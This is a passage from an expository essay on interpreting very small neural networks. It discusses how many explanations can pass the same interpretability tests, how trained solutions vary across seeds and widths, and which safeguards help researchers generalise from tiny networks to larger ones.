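Kolen himself also describes a principled way to choose the categories, in which two hidden states count as the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. If a network behaves like a finite-state machine, this rule gives the same smallest machine however the researcher first divided the plane. Van Rossem and Saxe reached the two-state parity machine by merging redundant states in this way. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extracted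 faithful machines from networks trained on every language in the Tomita benchmark, a standard set of simple artificial languages. Kolen's objection therefore has little force against networks like these, but it is much stronger against chaotic networks and the counters that Wiles and colleagues describe, for which no finite machine is correct.

### Many explanations can pass the same test

The smallest machine describes a network's behaviour but doesn't identify which units do what. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability support only one account of what each unit does. They trained a network without memory, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate circuit and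 search extensively for explanations.

| What they looked for | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits (parts of the network) | The part gives the right answers by itself | 85 |
| Readings of a circuit, with a logic gate for each unit | The gates agree with the units' activity on every input | 536 per circuit, on average |
| Places in the network where either of two algorithms might run | The algorithm correctly predicts the effects of interventions | 159 |

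A made-up network with two hidden units shows how one set of weights can be interpreted in two ways. Let the hidden units be $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + 3x_2 - 2)$, and let the output be $2u - v$, with anything above one half counting as true.

| Inputs | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one 0 and one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

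XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false. If we count any value of $u$ above 0 as true, but only a value of 4 as true for $v$, then $u$ computes OR and $v$ computes AND. But we could equally set the threshold for $u$ between 1 and 2 and the threshold for $v$ between 0 and 1. Then $u$ computes AND and $v$ computes OR, and this reading also fits every row.

An intervention can distinguish between the two readings. When the inputs are 1 and 0, both units hold 1. Resetting $u$ to 0, its value when both inputs are 0, lowers the output from 1 to −1, which counts as false. The reading in which $u$ is OR predicts this change, since OR has gone from true to false. The other reading predicts no change, because AND was false before the reset and remains false after it.

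Many candidates remained after interventions on the trained networks (the 159 in the table). When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of each hidden layer from two to five units, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, at least up to four gates, presumably because fewer units could be interpreted in more than one way.

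Some of this freedom comes from permissive tests. A circuit can pass even if it omits units that affect the full network, and an algorithm can pass without accounting for every unit. ARC's explanation of its ten-parameter network accounts for every unit, which leaves far less room for rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that would require researchers to account for all the network's states and justify anything they leave out.

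They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Similarly, two explanations of a network may both be good enough to predict and control it. But the choice between them matters when checking whether a second network uses the same strategy, because one has to decide which explanation to look for there.

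### Different seeds, different solutions

Even a simple task for two units can have several kinds of solution. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give an example that can be solved by hand. A linear network starts at (1, 0), receives no input, and has to be at (0, 1) two steps later. Write its weights as

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}.$$

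The first column of $W^2$ must then be (0, 1), which gives two conditions:

$$a^2 + bc = 0, \qquad c(a + d) = 1.$$

So $c = 1/(a+d)$ and $b = -a^2(a+d)$. Any values of $a$ and $d$ whose sum isn't zero give a perfect network. The solutions form two sheets, one where $a + d$ is positive and one where it is negative, and no path of perfect solutions connects them.

| $a$, $d$ | States during the task | What happens afterwards |
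|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | stays at the target |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) | goes round a loop of six states |
| 0.5, 0 | (1, 0), (0.5, 2), (0, 1) | fades towards (0, 0) |
| 0, −1 | (1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1) | alternates between the last two states |

The first three networks are on the same sheet, so we could turn any one of them into another by changing its weights gradually, without ever missing the target. Yet their plots show different mechanisms.

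Turner and colleagues then trained 10,000 two-unit tanh networks on a continuous version of the task, in which the state had to be at the target after ten time units. Some ended with a stable fixed point near the target and some with a limit cycle. In others, the state grew, passed through the target and decayed to zero. Some of these solutions formed a continuous surface in weight space, while others were isolated. The starting weights largely determined which kind of solution a network reached. Replacing tanh with ReLU eliminated the limit cycles and produced some networks whose state grew without limit.

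This task constrains networks unusually little, because it specifies the state at only one moment. The researchers therefore also trained 400 networks with 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks from neuroscience. They sorted the networks by a simplified diagram of their dynamics, including their behaviour beyond the training range.

| Task | Most common types of solution | Share of networks they cover |
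|---|---|---|
| Wait as long as the interval between two pulses, then respond | 4 | 93% |
| Compare the lengths of two intervals | 4 | 88% |
| Compare the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay | 8 | 69% |

When the first pulse arrived in the first task, one network started a countdown from the longest interval. The second pulse moved it back to an earlier point in the same countdown. If the second pulse came too late, the network had already responded. Another network followed a separate path after the second pulse. Both were accurate on the intervals used in training, where their outputs don't show this difference.

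Networks trained on other tasks reach much more similar solutions. Turner and colleagues contrast their results with a 2019 study of thousands of recurrent networks, in which Maheswaranathan, Williams and others found largely the same dynamics across networks on a few standard tasks. Bodén and colleagues compared about 200 two-unit counters, which also shared essentially one solution. Turner and colleagues conjecture that tasks requiring an informative output at every moment have fewer solutions than tasks requiring one only at the end.

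### Smaller tasks and networks may vary more

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks to find out what makes solutions vary. To compare the dynamics of two networks, they fitted a linear rule to each one's activity in an expanded set of coordinates. If $A_x$ and $A_y$ are the fitted rules, the distance between the networks is

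$$d = \min_C \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F,$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection. A small distance means that the two networks' states change over time in similar ways, even if the networks use different units for the same job. The researchers averaged this distance over all pairs from 50 seeds. They also compared the recurrent weights, and the networks' errors on trials with the delay or the whole trial doubled in length.

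Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics but more varied weights. For instance, their dynamics were more similar when they had to remember several signals at once instead of one, or remember a signal for longer. So the second premise can be true of the dynamics and false of the weights, and anyone who says that networks found "the same solution" has to specify which of the two they mean.

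Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike than smaller ones in their dynamics, weights and behaviour. For this comparison, they adjusted the training so that networks of different widths changed their internal activity by a similar amount as they learned. Without that adjustment, wider networks tend to rely more on their random starting weights, which can make them differ more from one another.

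These findings are a problem for anyone who relies on reductions, because simplifying the task and removing units both seem to make the dynamics less consistent across seeds. But the smallest networks in the comparison had 32 units, so the trend may not continue down to two units. An average distance also can't show whether the networks fall into a few distinct types or vary smoothly.

### When every seed agrees

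Agreement across seeds doesn't prove that a task has only one solution. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, using ten seeds at each of four sizes of starting weights. In one task, a cue indicated which of two streams of noisy numbers to add up. All 40 networks trained on this task learned the solution that earlier studies had reported, with one approximate line attractor for each stream.

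The researchers then trained another network with an extra penalty:

$$L' = L + \lambda S.$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $S$ measures how well a linear map can predict the first network's activity from the new network's. $S$ excludes the part of the activity that drives the output, because any two networks that do the task well must share it. The direction of prediction matters because a penalty on predicting the new network from the first would let the new network keep a copy of the standard solution and lower the penalty by adding a lot of irrelevant activity.

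The penalised networks solved the tasks in other ways. In the adding task, the state oscillated instead of moving along a line attractor. In a task that required remembering an angle, ordinary networks stored the angle as a fixed position on a ring, while a penalised network stored it in a pattern that kept rotating. Ordinary networks usually did better under the training conditions, though some of the differences were slight. But one penalised network did significantly better on the angle task when there was a lot of noise and the angle had to be remembered for a long time. The alternatives therefore differed from the standard solution in more than appearance.

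When networks trained from dozens of random seeds learn the same strategy, the reason may be the training method as much as the task. This matters especially in neuroscience, where researchers use trained networks to suggest how a brain might work, because a brain may not arrive at the solutions that gradient descent tends to find.

### What changes with width

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 hidden units to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them in order. They initially hypothesized that each position in the sequence would have its own subspace, meaning a separate set of directions in the hidden state. This was true of the largest networks but not of the smallest.

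The small networks distinguished positions by size instead. Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Let the symbols *a*, *b* and *c* have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Store the first symbol at full size, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth. The sequence *b*, *a*, *c* becomes

$$(0, 1) + 0.1\,(1, 0) + 0.01\,(-1, 0) = (0.09,\ 1).$$

This state points almost exactly along *b*, so the network outputs *b*. It then receives *b* back as its next input and subtracts it, leaving (0.09, 0), which points along *a*. Subtracting a tenth of *a* leaves (−0.01, 0), which points along *c*. Csordás and colleagues call such states onion representations, because the network has to peel off one symbol to read the next.

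To test each hypothesis, they changed the part of the hidden state that was supposed to hold a symbol and checked whether the network then repeated the sequence with that symbol replaced as intended. In the example above, changing the second symbol from *a* to *c* means adding 0.1 × ((−1, 0) − (1, 0)), which moves the state to (−0.11, 1).

| Hidden units | Sequences repeated correctly | Subspace for each symbol | Subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | Position stored by size |
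|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last three columns give the share of interventions that worked. Someone who studied only the 48-unit networks would have missed the subspaces, and testing only for subspaces would not have explained those networks.

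However, changes based on size worked at every width, even in networks with a separate subspace for each symbol, so the table doesn't show one strategy simply replacing another. Csordás and colleagues suspect this is because all the networks close their gates in sequence as they read, so a change in scale can imitate a change to a subspace. If so, the first premise is doubtful here too, because two descriptions pass intervention tests on the same network.

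The strategy also depends on whether a network receives its own outputs back as inputs. Networks of the same small size that didn't receive them used separate subspaces. Without that feedback, a network has no simple way to peel off the onion's outer layer. The results show that strategies can change with width, but they don't show what a two-unit network would do, because even the smallest GRUs here had 48 units.

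### A strategy that two units can't afford

In October 2026, Qian and Pehlevan, in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, described a strategy that depends on having many units. The task is to receive one number and output it after a delay $\tau$. The network is linear and changes continuously, and its readout has a fixed length of 1. Its activity cost is the squared length of the hidden state, added up over time and averaged over numbers with an average square of 1. They prove that for a network with $N$ units,

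$$\text{activity cost} \ge \frac{\tau}{N}.$$

One solution holds the number along the readout direction alone. If the activity fades at rate $s$, it has to start at $e^{s\tau}$ times the number to be the right size when the delay ends. The cost is then $e^{2s\tau}/(2s)$, which reaches its minimum of $e\tau$, or about $2.7\tau$, at $s = 1/(2\tau)$.

A network can instead use a chain of units. The number enters at one end as a very small signal, and each unit amplifies it and passes it on, so the activity is large only around the time of the output. With enough amplification, the cost for $N$ units is about $\pi\tau/N$. For 100 units that is about $0.03\tau$, roughly 85 times lower than for the single direction. A two-unit network can't get below $0.5\tau$, so a plot of one would not show how a large network reaches a much lower cost.

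Reducing activity makes the network more sensitive to noise. If the hidden state has a length of only 0.1 halfway through the delay and must produce an output of 1, some disturbance at that point must grow at least tenfold by the time of the output. Qian and Pehlevan show that the activity cost multiplied by a similar measure of noise sensitivity is at least $\tau^2$.

Ordinary training tends to find the single direction even in a large network, because gradient descent from small starting weights tends to reach solutions with small weights. A tiny network may therefore show how large networks trained in the usual way solve this task, but it may be a poor guide to networks that also have to keep their activity low. Brains may be more like these low-activity networks. When Qian and Pehlevan modelled recordings from the motor cortex of mice, the networks that matched best were trained with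 noise and moderate pressure to limit activity.

The chain also shows why a two-axis picture of a large network can mislead, just like the simplified views that failed on new data. In the networks that use activity most efficiently, the directions that most influence the output account for little of the variation in activity.

Some findings carry over to wider networks. Sharma and colleagues found that their 100-unit networks used the free region they had first seen with two units, and ghosts also appeared in Dinc and colleagues' unrestricted networks. In both cases, the general idea carried over better than the exact picture. Often the comparison isn't possible because nobody has explained the wider network yet, as with ARC's 432-parameter network.

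### Safeguards

The simplest way to test the second premise is to train more seeds, which Turner and colleagues' results show can reveal different solutions. If one run in ten ends in a different solution, five seeds will all miss it 59% of the time, and 30 seeds will all miss it 4% of the time. Even when 40 networks agree, as Qian and Pehlevan's did, up to about 7% of runs could still end in a different solution (the upper limit at 95% confidence, treating the networks as random draws from one process). It also helps to report the share of runs that match the picture, which was only 8% to 54% for Sharma and colleagues' two-unit networks. But more seeds won't reveal a solution that ordinary training never reaches. To find one, a researcher has to change the objective, for example by adding a penalty for similarity.

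The networks also need tests outside the training range. In Turner and colleagues' interval task, longer intervals revealed differences between the networks that did not show up in normal trials. Measurements of the networks' activity during normal trials predicted the type of solution only modestly, scoring 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

There is also clear evidence for varying the width. Csordás and colleagues needed networks of several sizes to see that the subspaces appear only in larger ones. Testing several intermediate widths is better than comparing one tiny network with one large one, because the change may be gradual. Researchers should also check whether internal activity changes as much during training in wider networks as in narrower ones, or they may mistake a difference in learning for an effect of size.

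A stronger test is to use a small model to predict what larger networks will do before training them. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* provides the best example. Its researchers represented each of two ways to delay a response by a toy model with one adjustable number. For a limit cycle, the model is

$$x(t) = \sin(2\pi r t),$$

and the output switches on when $x$ becomes negative, at $t = 1/(2r)$. If a training step makes $r$ too small, the switch comes after the end of the trial and learning stops, as in Dinc and colleagues' no-learning zone. The researchers calculated that doubling the delay divides the largest usable step size by 4 to 8 for a limit cycle and by 16 to 32 for a slow region, so long delays and large steps should favour limit cycles.

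They then trained more than 35,000 full networks on a related task and found that the largest usable step size fell as the delay to the power of 2.4, so doubling the delay divided the step size by about 5.3. That power is within the range predicted for limit cycles. When the networks also had to stay silent after responding, the power was about 1.6, which is outside the range, although the calculation had not included a silent period. This is good evidence that a very small model can be used to predict which mechanism larger networks will learn, but it doesn't show that the mechanism will look the same in detail.

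Intervening on the hidden state tests the first premise, and can also test whether a second network uses the same strategy as the first. It ruled out one of the two readings in the XOR example and showed that the smallest GRUs did not use separate subspaces. It works best when the rival descriptions predict different results. Passing such a test does not establish that an explanation is the only one, as Méloux and colleagues' 159 surviving candidates show.

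Researchers can also treat the tiny network's strategy as only a hypothesis about other systems. Ji-An and colleagues did this when they tested the drift-to-the-other rule in a standard learning model. The test's success didn't depend on whether wider networks, or networks trained from other random seeds, would have learned the same rule.

Tiny networks can also be used to test interpretability methods, which requires neither the second premise nor the third. Méloux and colleagues could count so many rival explanations only because their networks were so small. Using 48-unit networks, Csordás and colleagues showed that methods that look only for subspaces can miss how a network stores information, and this is true whether or not larger networks ever use onion representations. A method's success on a tiny network is less informative than its failure, because the method may work only when the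 network is small, as ARC's region-by-region check does.
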